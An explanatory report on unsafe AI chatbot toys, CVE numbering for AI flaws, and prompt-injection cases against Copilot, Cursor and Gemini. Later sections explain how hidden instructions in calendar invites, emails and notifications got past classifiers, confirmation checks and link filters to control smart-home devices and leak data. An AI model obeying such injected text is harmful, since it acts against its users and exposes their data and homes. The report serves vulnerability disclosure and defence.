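A week was a short time for testing. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 trials without a failure. If each trial were an hour-long conversation held aloud, running them one after another would take more than twelve days without a break. FoloToy could have run many at once or simulated them in text, but it didn't say in its statement whether it did.

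Independent tests are decent evidence that Kumma improved and stayed improved for a year. PIRG tried the bear again in December 2025, and Harding reports that it no longer explained sexual kinks or how to light a match. In PIRG's tests for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they went on for a long time, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The tests don't show which remedy was responsible, because FoloToy changed the models and the filters at about the same time. The suspension may have mattered mostly because it pressured FoloToy to do both.

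Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, shows what can happen without that pressure. PIRG found in December 2025 that the toy would discuss sexual topics. Alilo advertised it as running on GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with the company, had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain and was investigating. Alilo might have bought access through a reseller, or the advertisement might have been wrong. Either way, OpenAI had no obvious account to suspend. Alilo promised a rigorous review, but a year later the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers after its safeguards weakened over a long conversation, as Daily Voice reports.

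### Later tests and the retailers' response

Other groups found similar problems in 2026. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Miko 3, Curio's Grem and a toy called Bondu in January. It judged 27% of their answers unsuitable for children, although all three toys had safeguards for sensitive topics. The testers chose questions to find problems, so the figure doesn't show how often a child would hear such answers in normal use. Some of the failures were serious. When a tester posing as a child asked for a good place to jump from, Miko 3 suggested places where a fall could kill, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026).

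PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. Alilo's bunny and a $120 panda from GoLabs did worst. Both gave sexually explicit answers, and the panda listed ten places in a house to look for knives. Miko says PIRG named its platform as having the most consistent safeguards of those tested, which is hard to reconcile with Common Sense Media's results from January. Miko may have changed its software between the tests, or the two groups may have asked different questions. In *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026), Miko also claimed that its products beat leading general-purpose models on child safety, but it was citing internal benchmarks.

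*AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that by 21 November, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled toys that PIRG had flagged. Two days later, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling all children's chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe, and to warn earlier buyers and offer them refunds. By early December, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands and was requiring sellers of AI toys to get approval first.

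A retailer can remove a toy without knowing which model is inside, so it avoids the difficulty OpenAI had with Alilo. But the eight brands that lost their listings included Miko, whose safeguards had improved, as well as GoLabs and Alilo, whose safeguards had failed. Fairplay, the children's advocacy group that helped organise the letter, says Amazon hasn't explained how approval will work. If Amazon wants approval to reward better safeguards, it will have to require test results and repeat the tests when a toymaker changes the model. California and New York have passed temporary bans on selling many of these toys.

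### Providers' rules on products for children

OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek bar children under 13 from their main chatbots, according to NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*. Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18 but lets children use versions that other companies have modified with safeguards. The rules for developers are looser. OpenAI doesn't forbid them from making toys for children under 13, but it requires them to keep minors safe and follow the relevant privacy laws, including getting parental consent.

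There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because a model that is unsuitable for a child on its own may be acceptable in a toy if the toymaker adds filters, limits the toy's memory and restricts it to stories and games. But somebody has to check that these safeguards work. OpenAI told PIRG that it gives developers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations, but Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toymakers have to use those tools. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had published its findings.

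PIRG also tested how AI providers vet developers who sign up for model access. In a March 2026 study, it registered as a developer with several providers and met "no substantive vetting" at Google, OpenAI and xAI about whether its product was for children, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Anthropic did ask, but PIRG was still able to build a chatbot that acted as a children's teddy bear on Anthropic's platform, as well as on Google's and OpenAI's. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, the work took 15 minutes, and PIRG counted more than 20 toys that appeared to run on OpenAI's technology.

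It would be worth asking customers at sign-up whether they make toys, even though they could easily lie. If a toymaker identified itself, the provider could apply stricter filters to its account from the first day and would know whom to contact when a report arrived. A false answer would make it easier to justify suspending the account later. Toymakers that buy access through a reseller would still be a problem, since the provider may never see their names.

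### Faults outside the model

Several of the faults that PIRG found are unrelated to how a language model responds. For example, Ropet's robotic pet unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in a mode that the company says prevents new photos. The ordinary disclosure process suits a broken privacy setting like this, and replacing the toy's language model would probably not fix it.

The same report found that Ropet's pet and Curio's rocket listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on. This may be a deliberate design choice, in which case there is no bug to patch and the companies would have to change their products. Toys posed this kind of risk before they used chatbots. In 2015, Mattel's Hello Barbie could speak only lines that writers had scripted, but it also sent recordings of children to a server. Mattel withdrew it after a backlash over hacking and privacy.

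Some strange answers also result from faults outside the language model. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for older players, and then chatted about the game with a user whose age was set to five. The fault was in speech recognition, since the language model responded sensibly to the words it received. Someone reading only the toy's reply would probably have blamed the language model.

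When a toymaker changes model providers to stop harmful answers, it can also change who holds recordings or transcripts of children. PIRG's R.J. Cross told Giella that a child's words may go to the toymaker, to the company that runs the model and possibly to others. If Kumma did move from OpenAI to Coze, its conversations would have started going to a different company. A toymaker's safety audit should therefore cover both the toy's answers and who receives children's data.

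## When a flaw receives a CVE number

PIRG reported Kumma's failures under the toy's name, so readers couldn't tell whether other toys running the same model had them. Software makers can refer to a shared flaw more precisely by its CVE number. The CVE Program, an international scheme backed by CISA, authorises companies, coordinators and researchers to assign these numbers as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). A CVE number doesn't measure how dangerous a flaw is or mean that a fix exists.

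The CVE Program sets the criteria in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August 2026. A CNA has to decide whether a vulnerability exists, which product has it, who may assign the number, and whether to assign one when users have nothing to install.

### Whether there is a vulnerability

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second part of the definition is "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows the violation of a security policy. A calendar invitation that makes an assistant forward private messages easily meets the first part. A jailbreak that gets an obscene poem out of a phone doesn't, and whether it meets the second part depends on whether the maker's content rules are a security policy, as under ISO's definition. The program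 also tells CNAs not to count behaviour as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker extra access.

Another rule probably excludes many jailbreaks of products that use content classifiers. Under it, getting past a detection method that is "inherently imperfect" shouldn't count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw. Apple could invoke this rule against RSAC's attack on its filters, since every filter misses something. RSAC could answer that a filter that the same technique defeats 76 times out of 100 is fundamentally ineffective. The rules don't set a failure rate above which a filter counts as fundamentally ineffective.

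CNAs should normally treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially if the settings are surprising or give an attacker direct access. This could apply to an assistant that opens a smart lock without asking, even if nobody thinks the model is defective. A CNA that can't decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability after a good-faith effort should assign a number.

### Which product gets the number

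Every CVE record must list at least one product that is affected or might be. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one number. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, the numbering depends on whether that functionality can be used securely. If it can, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number. If it can't, one number covers all of them. A CNA that isn't sure should assign separate numbers.

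This rule isn't specific to language models, but it bears on the main disagreement about them. A hotel's web page could redirect the travel app's messages, but the developer could have shown the user the real recipient and asked for confirmation. Because the model could be used securely, the CVE number belongs to the app, and another app with the same omission would get its own number.

An app that only summarises web pages is a harder case. If hidden text makes the summary false, a confirmation prompt doesn't help, and the developer can't reliably prevent the problem except by stopping the app from reading the page. Someone could argue that the model can't be used securely for this task, so one CVE number should cover every such app. A CNA could reply that a misleading summary has no security impact.

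CNAs also have to decide how many flaws a product has, mainly by asking whether engineers could fix each one independently. Suppose Samsung could stop one injection in Bixby by removing a permission and another by blocking remote images. Those would be two vulnerabilities, although Samsung might treat them as one under its bounty rule on duplicates.

If a company blocks one version of an attack but a reworded version still works, the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may treat the remaining problem as a new vulnerability or keep using the old number. Two companies with equally incomplete fixes could therefore end up with very different numbers of CVE records.

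### Who may assign it

The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose scope fits best, usually the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a Root, an organisation that oversees CNAs, must decide whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, the Root has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to direct another CNA to assign a number.

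If the flaw isn't public and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute procedure to get a CVE number. Researchers who publish the flaw can get one faster, which gives them a reason to publish even though the system otherwise encourages private reporting.

If a device maker that is a CNA learns of a flaw in a supplier's component, it must notify the supplier and, if the supplier is also a CNA, give it the first chance to assign a CVE number. Samsung would defer to Google on a flaw in Gemini itself, but not on a flaw arising from a permission that Samsung had granted to Gemini. Small app developers and toymakers are unlikely to be CNAs, so requests for CVE numbers for their products usually have to go to a coordinator or to a CNA of last resort, which handles flaws that no other CNA covers.

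The August 2026 update also requires CNAs to offer a way to request a number without terms that would interfere with assigning it or publishing the record. A CNA that doesn't do this effectively gives up its right to go first. A company therefore can't require every request to go through a bug bounty with a confidentiality clause.

### Cloud services

A flaw on Google's servers can receive a CVE number even though a phone's owner can't install a patch there. The CVE Program made assignment technology-neutral in its 2024 rules. Notes from a workshop that October, published by the CVE Program (2024), summarize the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" Under the current rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must not refuse a number only because the flaw is in a cloud service or an AI system.

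That doesn't oblige companies to number every cloud flaw. A CNA should assign a number if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and the flaw is public or about to be. It should also disclose and number any flaw that could cause significant harm, or that requires people outside the company to act or assess their risk. So a flaw can deserve a number even if users don't have to do anything. However, these are recommendations. A CNA must not number a flaw that nobody is going to disclose, so a company that fixes its servers without disclosing the flaw leaves no CVE record.

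When every product in a record exists only as a hosted service, the CNA must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing records for cloud flaws that need no customer action, and Google adopted a similar practice later that year. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) record a concern that other CNAs might misunderstand their obligations as a result.

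Here is how the rules would probably apply to a few cases.

| Case | Product in the record | Who decides first | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden web text changes the recipient of a travel app's message | The app | Its developer, if a CNA; otherwise another CNA whose scope covers it | A number, and an app update for users |
| An injected invitation makes a cloud assistant leak messages | The assistant | The company that runs it | A number is appropriate if the flaw becomes public, but company policies vary |
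| A pupil gets a homework app to explain drinking games | None | – | No number |
| Someone has tampered with the model inside a phone | The model, or the system software containing it | The model's supplier or the device maker | A number is allowed but not required |

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI, which can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, published its assignment policy in November 2025. It excludes what it calls model safety vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and asks people to report these through other channels. It generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes, including those that require user action, but generally not to flaws on its servers. A flaw must also be exploitable and important, so misconfigurations and purely informational findings don't get a number.

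The policy doesn't list prompt injection among its exclusions. An injection that made ChatGPT send someone's email to a stranger would compromise the confidentiality of data, so it would fall within the policy's scope. But the flaw would generally get no CVE number if OpenAI fixed it on its own servers. The same flaw in a program that OpenAI distributes for people's computers would probably get one if the fix came in a new version.

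The distinction between servers and distributed software makes practical sense because people mostly use CVE numbers to find out what they need to update, and they have nothing to update when OpenAI fixes a flaw on its own servers. The distinction is less convincing when a flaw leaked data before the fix. A company whose employees had connected ChatGPT to their email might need to investigate what leaked, and one of the CVE Program's reasons for assigning a number is that outsiders need to assess their risk.

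OpenAI's policy is also hard to reconcile with the ban on refusing a number only because a flaw is in the cloud. The company could argue that its policy depends on whether users have to act, not on the technology, and that the word "generally" allows exceptions. A researcher who disagrees has a remedy once the flaw is public. A CNA that announced in advance that it wouldn't assign a number then loses its exclusive right to decide, and a Root has to review the case. This wouldn't help much with a jailbreak, because the Root would still have to find a security impact.

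### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA makes chips and much of the software that runs AI models on them. Its paper *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model is a file of numbers that other software loads and uses. The paper attributes most supposed model vulnerabilities to flaws in that software, tampering in the supply chain, or statistical behaviour that every model shows to some degree.

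Two questions have been proposed for deciding whether to give a model a CVE number: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no.

If outsiders copy a model by sending it huge numbers of queries, NVIDIA's view is that the service should have restricted access. If a model repeats private training data, NVIDIA says the operator should monitor queries or add other protections. If loading a model file runs hidden malicious code, NVIDIA attributes the fault to the file format or the loading software. It treats jailbreaks as a failure of the application to detect or limit hostile input.

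NVIDIA compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which the database works as designed and the website is at fault for passing on a visitor's text unsafely. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a website's developer can send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. App developers have no equally reliable way to do this with a language model, so they can limit what an injected instruction achieves but can't stop the model from following it.

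NVIDIA makes one exception, for models deliberately poisoned during training, for instance to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears. Such a model is a distinct file with a reproducible defect, and people could use a CVE number to identify which file to stop using. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checking where data and models come from is often the better remedy. The CVE Program's rules similarly allow, but don't require, a number for a product that someone has modified to be malicious.

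Counts of published flaws partly support NVIDIA's position. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories about packages related to language models. The most common weakness was code injection, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. The study found no weakness specific to language models. One typical flaw let an attacker run code through a template in spacy-llm, a package for using language models to process text.

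Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had AI agents classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 2,000 of them, or about 1.57%, were relevant to AI. Two thirds of those were conventional flaws in software that AI systems depend on, and the other third, about 670 records, involved attacks on the AI itself.

Neither study can show that flaws in models are rare, though, because both included only flaws that somebody had decided to publish in a system built for software. GitHub's advisories, by definition, cover software packages. If companies follow NVIDIA's advice or OpenAI's policy, jailbreaks and many server-side flaws will be missing from such counts, however common they are.

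### The case for cataloguing model flaws

Two RAND researchers presented *Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities* at the 2025 VulnCon, the annual conference of the CVE Program and FIRST. They tried to map AI vulnerabilities onto the existing systems for numbering, classifying and scoring flaws. They asked whether those systems can adapt or whether AI needs new ones, and described newer disclosure schemes designed for AI. A reviewer objected that the talk offered no new data, so it is better read as a statement of the problem than as evidence for numbering models.

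A later and more substantive RAND report, *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), identifies 31 classes of vulnerability across the parts of a generative AI system, from its training data to its user interface. Most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws because they result from how a model learns and what it learns from. Many can be only partly patched and can persist from one version of a model to the next. The researchers want clear criteria for cataloguing these weaknesses and including them in the systems that organisations already use to manage vulnerabilities.

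If poisoned training data weakens a model that dozens of products use, a separate CVE record for each product would hide the common cause. This is a reason to doubt NVIDIA's view that the real vulnerabilities are in the software around the model. A flaw doesn't need a complete repair to receive a CVE number, since CVE Numbering Authorities should assign one whether or not a fix is available.

But the same findings also support NVIDIA's position. When nearly every model shares a weakness in every version, a CNA has little to put in the fields for affected and fixed versions. Such a weakness might belong in a catalogue of types of weakness, which is separate from CVE. Assigning a CVE number to a model makes most sense when one version is measurably worse than another. For example, an update to an openly released model might cut the success rate of an attack from 60% to 3%. Thousands of developers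 with their own copies would then have good reason to want a CVE number identifying the version to replace, although someone would still have to decide whether 3% counts as fixed.

The CVE Program has an AI Working Group to resolve this question, but it has moved slowly. At a Board meeting in December 2024, one member said the program urgently needed to define when AI flaws should get numbers, because outside organisations might otherwise decide for it. The group then had about 30 members and was preparing a survey on the question. In January 2025 it was drafting a document for the Board, according to that month's Board minutes. By the summer it had collected a sample of existing AI-related records and was working on a playbook for assigning numbers, with a first draft due in July.

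The Board saw a draft of the playbook that autumn. According to the October 2025 minutes in the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), it concentrated on prompt injection and on flaws in how software loads models. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not in the models themselves. *Models and Systems* (2025), another VulnCon talk, made much the same argument. Board members were still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The rules that took effect ten months later mention AI only in the clause forbidding CNAs to base CVE assignment on the type of technology alone.

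So the working group's view of where most flaws are is closer to NVIDIA's than to RAND's. It does accept that prompt injection can warrant a CVE number, so many attacks on phone assistants can receive one, provided that the number is assigned to the assistant.

### The weakness class for prompt injection

A CVE number identifies one flaw in particular products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of flaw, so many CVE records can share one CWE class. The class for prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and an AI working group contributed to it that September, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024).

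The name refers to building the prompt because that is where the software mixes trusted instructions with other people's text. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* explains that a system may assemble prompts from data that outsiders control, including text from other products or from websites such as Wikipedia. Since the model often can't tell whose instructions to follow, the developer who assembles the prompt gets the blame, as a website's developer does for SQL injection.

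This makes the class useful to developers, because they can control which outside text to include and what the model may do after reading it. The catalogue also suggests testing a system with known injection techniques and reviewing its design. But the word "neutralization" overstates what developers can do. A fixed rule can neutralise a dangerous character in a database query, while no equivalent rule makes a sentence in an email harmless to a language model.

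A recent record assigned to CWE-1427 shows how broadly the class can be applied. In August 2026, CISA reviewed a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of ready-made functions for AI agents. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a crafted prompt could bypass the step that asks a person for consent and then run code on the agent's computer. Upgrading to version 0.8.5 fixes the flaw. The consent step is ordinary software, though, and should have worked regardless of what the prompt made the model do.

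### Five records

NVIDIA and RAND mostly argue about principles, but published records show what CNAs actually do with AI flaws.

EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, was an indirect prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email that Copilot later read while answering an unrelated question, and Copilot could then leak private information without the user clicking anything. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw, and Microsoft published the CVE number in June 2025. The number was assigned to a flaw in Copilot, not in the underlying language model. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Under OpenAI's policy, the same kind of flaw in ChatGPT would generally not receive a CVE number.

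GitLab is a platform where programmers store code and track problems to fix, called issues. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, according to the record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, which lists the flaw under CWE-1427. The flaw affected versions from 16.0 onwards, and GitLab fixed it in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. Many organisations run GitLab on their own computers, so in this case they could use the CVE number to find out which version they needed.

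CVE-2025-54135 was a flaw in Cursor's AI code editor. The editor asked for approval before changing certain sensitive settings files, but not before creating them. A prompt injection could therefore get the AI agent to create a settings file that ran the attacker's commands. Cursor fixed the editor in version 1.3.9. The model still couldn't distinguish an attacker's instructions from a user's, but an attacker could no longer use them to run commands in this way.

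Samsung's CVE-2026-21055 concerns Bixby, but it is an ordinary software flaw rather than a weakness in how a model responds to input, so the repair belongs in Samsung's code. A count of AI flaws that included every record naming an AI assistant would wrongly include this one.

| Record | What the number identifies | Where the fix was made | What users had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft's servers | Nothing |
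| GitLab | GitLab | New versions of GitLab | Upgrade any copy they ran themselves |
| Cursor | The Cursor editor | The editor's code | Install version 1.3.9 or later |
| Strands Agents Tools | Amazon's set of tools | The tools' code | Upgrade to 0.8.5 or later |

These four records fit NVIDIA's rule that CVE numbers belong to applications, and none required retraining a model. But the applications didn't necessarily cause the problem. In each case the attacker relied on a model following text that it should have ignored, and the company found it quicker to limit the damage than to fix the model. A report of the model's underlying weakness alone probably wouldn't belong in any of these records.

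### What users lose without a number

When a flaw is in open-source code that Apple also ships, Apple often lists the CVE number someone else assigned in its security notes and states that its software is among the affected projects. Anyone who has read about the flaw can then search Apple's notes for the number to find which update fixes it, and can do the same for other companies' products. The CVE Program requires a single number for a flaw in shared code, and it recommends that a product's advisory cite the library's number.

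People who use AI products often have no comparable way to identify a flaw. Suppose a phone assistant, a smart speaker and a children's toy all run the same model, and a researcher finds that it obeys hidden text in calendar entries. Without a CVE number, each company might describe the flaw differently or not at all. If one said it had "improved safeguards", an owner couldn't tell whether that referred to the same flaw. Even separate numbers for the three products would help, if each record referred to the others.

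Few people look up CVE numbers for their own phones, so most of the loss from a missing number is indirect. Employers scan devices for known flaws with software that relies mostly on CVE records. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* says the makers of these scanners have struggled to keep up even with the AI flaws that do have numbers. Expel sells security monitoring, so it has an interest in the problem. Retailers, journalists and consumer groups also lose a way to check whether a company has had the same kind of failure before.

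When a server-side flaw gets no CVE number, people mainly lose the record of it. When Google fixes a prompt injection flaw in Gemini on its servers, the assistant on a phone may be safe by the next morning without its owner doing anything. But the owner could still learn from a CVE record when the assistant was exposed and what sort of data an attacker could have taken.

CERT/CC numbers its vulnerability notes, including those on jailbreaks, so researchers can refer precisely to a jailbreak even if it has no CVE number. Scanners and company advisories use CERT/CC's numbers far less than CVE numbers, though.

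A CVE number is also less useful if its record is vague. CNAs have to specify the type or cause of a flaw, but they don't have to use CWE-1427 or the words "prompt injection". In its January 2026 record for another Copilot leak, Microsoft attributed the leak to improper input checking, so anyone searching for prompt injections by weakness class would miss it.

### The CVE Program and the US database in 2026

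In 2026, the number of ordinary flaws that people are finding with AI has been a more pressing problem for the CVE Program than flaws in AI models. By about mid-April, CNAs had published 18,247 records for the year, 27.9% more than in the same period in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Jerry Gamblin, who tracks these figures, expected about 70,000 by the end of the year, compared with 48,171 in 2025.

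More than 700 people registered for the CVE Program's July forum on AI-enabled discovery. The forum notes (CVE Program, 2026) describe duplicate and invented reports, backlogs in publishing records, and widespread burnout. Some participants found AI useful for drafting records and reproducing flaws, but usually not enough to make up for the extra reports. Participants mentioned prompt attacks only as one of several new risks, and they reached no clear consensus on how far the program should change. In August, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik predicted that the program "will find a way to scale", according to OODA Loop's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*.

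Assigning a CVE number to a model-level flaw takes an experienced person's judgement, which is the scarcest resource. An analyst can often confirm an overflow in an image decoder from one crash, but numbering a prompt injection requires deciding whether there was a secure way to use the model and which of several products is at fault. A CNA with a long backlog has a strong incentive to postpone those decisions.

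The program is also giving AI companies a larger role. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI developers can assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other organisations' products. They must provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. They can't assign a number if the product's maker is a CNA. Otherwise, they can assign one 72 hours after contacting the maker, unless another CNA already has.

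Through the pilot, flaws in apps and toys whose makers have never dealt with the CVE Program could get CVE numbers. A model provider could also end up in the awkward position of assigning a number to a prompt injection in a customer's app when its own model was part of the cause. The pilot doesn't give outsiders any new way to get a number for a flaw in the provider's model.

A CVE record is often short, and the US National Vulnerability Database has traditionally added a severity score, a weakness class and a list of affected products. NIST, which runs the database, can no longer keep up with every record. In 2026 it began to prioritise some records, including those for software used within the federal government and software critical to security. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA had already given one, according to a summary by the security blogger rootkith-1.

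As a result, the company that makes an AI assistant will often be the only one to score its flaws under CVSS, and NIST's analysts will be less likely to correct a doubtful attack complexity rating. A talking toy is also unlikely to be in a priority group.

Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, doesn't think the change is a disaster. In *Dispatch from VulnCon* (2026), he argues that CISA's Vulnrichment project, which adds risk information to CVE records, has already mostly replaced NIST's work for a first assessment. Beardsley used to run CISA's vulnerability response section, so he isn't neutral, but CISA has assessed both the GitLab and the Strands flaws. It found no sign that attackers had exploited either, and judged that neither attack was easy to automate.

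It also rated the technical impact of both as "total", the higher of two values. That seems right for the Strands flaw, which let an attacker run code, but is harder to understand for the GitLab flaw, which the record describes only as exposing the contents of a private issue.

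## Fixes made on the provider's servers

Or Yair, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, helped report prompt injections in Google's Gemini assistant twice in 2025. The first report led Google to add several defences. The second, about two months after Google described those defences, showed a way around one of them. Google made both repairs on its own servers, so nobody had to install anything.

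### Hidden instructions in calendar invitations

In the first report, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) describe the attack on smart shutters that helped to explain Google's "rogue actions". They hid instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and, for some attacks, in email subject lines. They tested only their own accounts. When the user asked Gemini about the week's events, it read the hidden instructions along with the real appointments. An attacker needed to know little more than the victim's email address.

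Gemini uses a central model that plans the work and passes tasks to agents, such as one for Calendar and one for Google Home. Google didn't let one agent start another, which should have prevented a calendar entry from controlling the shutters. But the calendar agent's output went back to the central model, and the hidden text could include an instruction for that model to act only after the user's next ordinary reply. Another researcher had demonstrated this trick, called delayed tool invocation, against Gemini in February 2024, according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025).

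In a flat in Tel Aviv, the researchers got Gemini to open the shutters, turn off the lights and switch on the boiler. On an Android phone, it started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video, opened a web page that revealed the user's approximate location, and sent meeting titles and email subjects to an outside server. It also deleted appointments and read abuse aloud. The researchers count 14 attacks, but they didn't demonstrate three of them (phishing, disinformation and a self-spreading email) separately, and instead used other results to argue that these were possible.

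The researchers rated the risks by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a car security standard. The impact of an attack is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy ratings. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. A typical attack needs a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a routine question from the victim (2). That averages 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as very likely. Like CVSS, this method doesn't measure how often the attack works.

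Nassi and colleagues concluded that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk. Their text lists ten of the 14 threats at those levels, which is 71%. They probably counted the Zoom attack twice, once for each way of delivering it, since 11 of 15 is 73%. The error hardly matters, but some of the ratings are also debatable. They rate opening a window as critical because a stranger could photograph the resident through it, but they rate the danger of burglary one level lower.

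The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025 through Google's bounty programme. Google asked for 90 days and met with the researchers on 6 March. On 26 June, 124 days after the report, it sent them a statement for the paper listing the defences it had deployed. The researchers presented the work in August.

In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. Andy Wen, a security manager for Google Workspace, made a better objection, telling Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the attacks had arrived in an email subject or a document title. Wen also said that no malicious hackers had used the flaws, and that prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare" in the real world.

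### Content classifiers and confirmation steps

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five defences around the model, which Google had also trained to resist injections. The most important in these cases are the content classifiers and the confirmation step.

The classifiers examine emails, files and other outside content for instructions aimed at the assistant. Google built them using a catalogue of attacks collected partly through its bounty programme. If all the content looks malicious, Gemini refuses to answer, but if only some of it does, Gemini leaves that part out and answers from the rest. A classifier can therefore stop attacks that involve no action, such as a false message that Gemini would have read aloud.

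Detection of malicious prompts fails when hostile text looks ordinary. The security company Miggo wrote a calendar entry that read like a request the user might make, and it got past the separate model Google used to detect malicious prompts. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised their private meetings and wrote the summary into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company calendars. Google confirmed the flaw and had mitigated it by January 2026, when SiliconANGLE covered it in *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data*.

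A classifier can also be too strict. If one message in an inbox contains malicious content, Gemini may decline to summarise any of the messages, according to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*. A false alarm, such as one triggered by a harmless newsletter about prompt injection, would presumably have the same effect.

A confirmation step comes later, holding the action the model has chosen until the user approves it. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists them and waits for approval. As with the travel app, the attacker's wording doesn't matter, but the step only covers actions that somebody has chosen to include. Miggo's attack created an event rather than deleting one, apparently without the user being asked. A confirmation step also doesn't prevent false answers, and it is useless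 if the user doesn't understand what they are approving.

| Defence | What it can stop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | Text that resembles known attacks | Misses plausible requests; blocks some harmless content |
| Reminders to the model, placed around outside text | Some instructions that the classifier missed | The model may follow the instructions anyway |
| Link and image checks | Links to unsafe sites; images that would carry data out | An approved address may redirect to something else |
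| Confirmation step | Actions on Google's list, however the attacker words them | The user may approve something they didn't understand |
| Notice that Gemini blocked something | Nothing directly, though it may make the user more careful | The user gets no notice of attacks that succeed |

Link checks work only if they cover every way data can leave the system. The security company Tenable found that an attacker could make Gemini send out private data through its browsing tool, as part of the request for a web page. Filters on what Gemini displayed didn't help, because the data left before Gemini displayed anything. Google has since fixed this flaw too.

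### The notification attack

Yair next looked at phone notifications. On Android, Gemini can read them aloud, including messages from WhatsApp, Slack and SMS. Anyone who can message the user can therefore give the model text to read, without sending an invitation or getting a malicious app onto the phone.

Google's first fix had worked against the original trick. Yair reports in SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) that Gemini refused every time he hid an instruction telling it to open the window when the user next said "yes" or "thanks". Gemini did open the window if the user asked it to, or if the hidden text made Gemini ask whether to open it and the user then said yes. From trial and error outside Google, Yair concluded that a check was comparing the user's reply with Gemini's last output to decide whether a "yes" made sense as permission.

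This kind of check works only if the user took in everything in Gemini's output, which isn't always the case with a voice assistant. Gemini didn't read some on-screen text aloud, and it could ask a question in a language the user didn't know. A driver might hear only a harmless question and answer yes, while the system's record also contained a question about opening the windows at home. The check matched the driver's yes to that second question and allowed the action.

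The calendar attacks involved a similar mismatch. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* explains that Gemini read all the events but showed only the first five unless the user asked for more. A user could therefore look through the list and never see the poisoned entry.

By faking permission this way, Yair could again control smart-home devices and start a Zoom video call. For the Zoom call, he also had to get past Google's link check. Gemini compared each address with a list of sites known to be safe or unsafe, but it then followed a redirect from an approved address without user confirmation.

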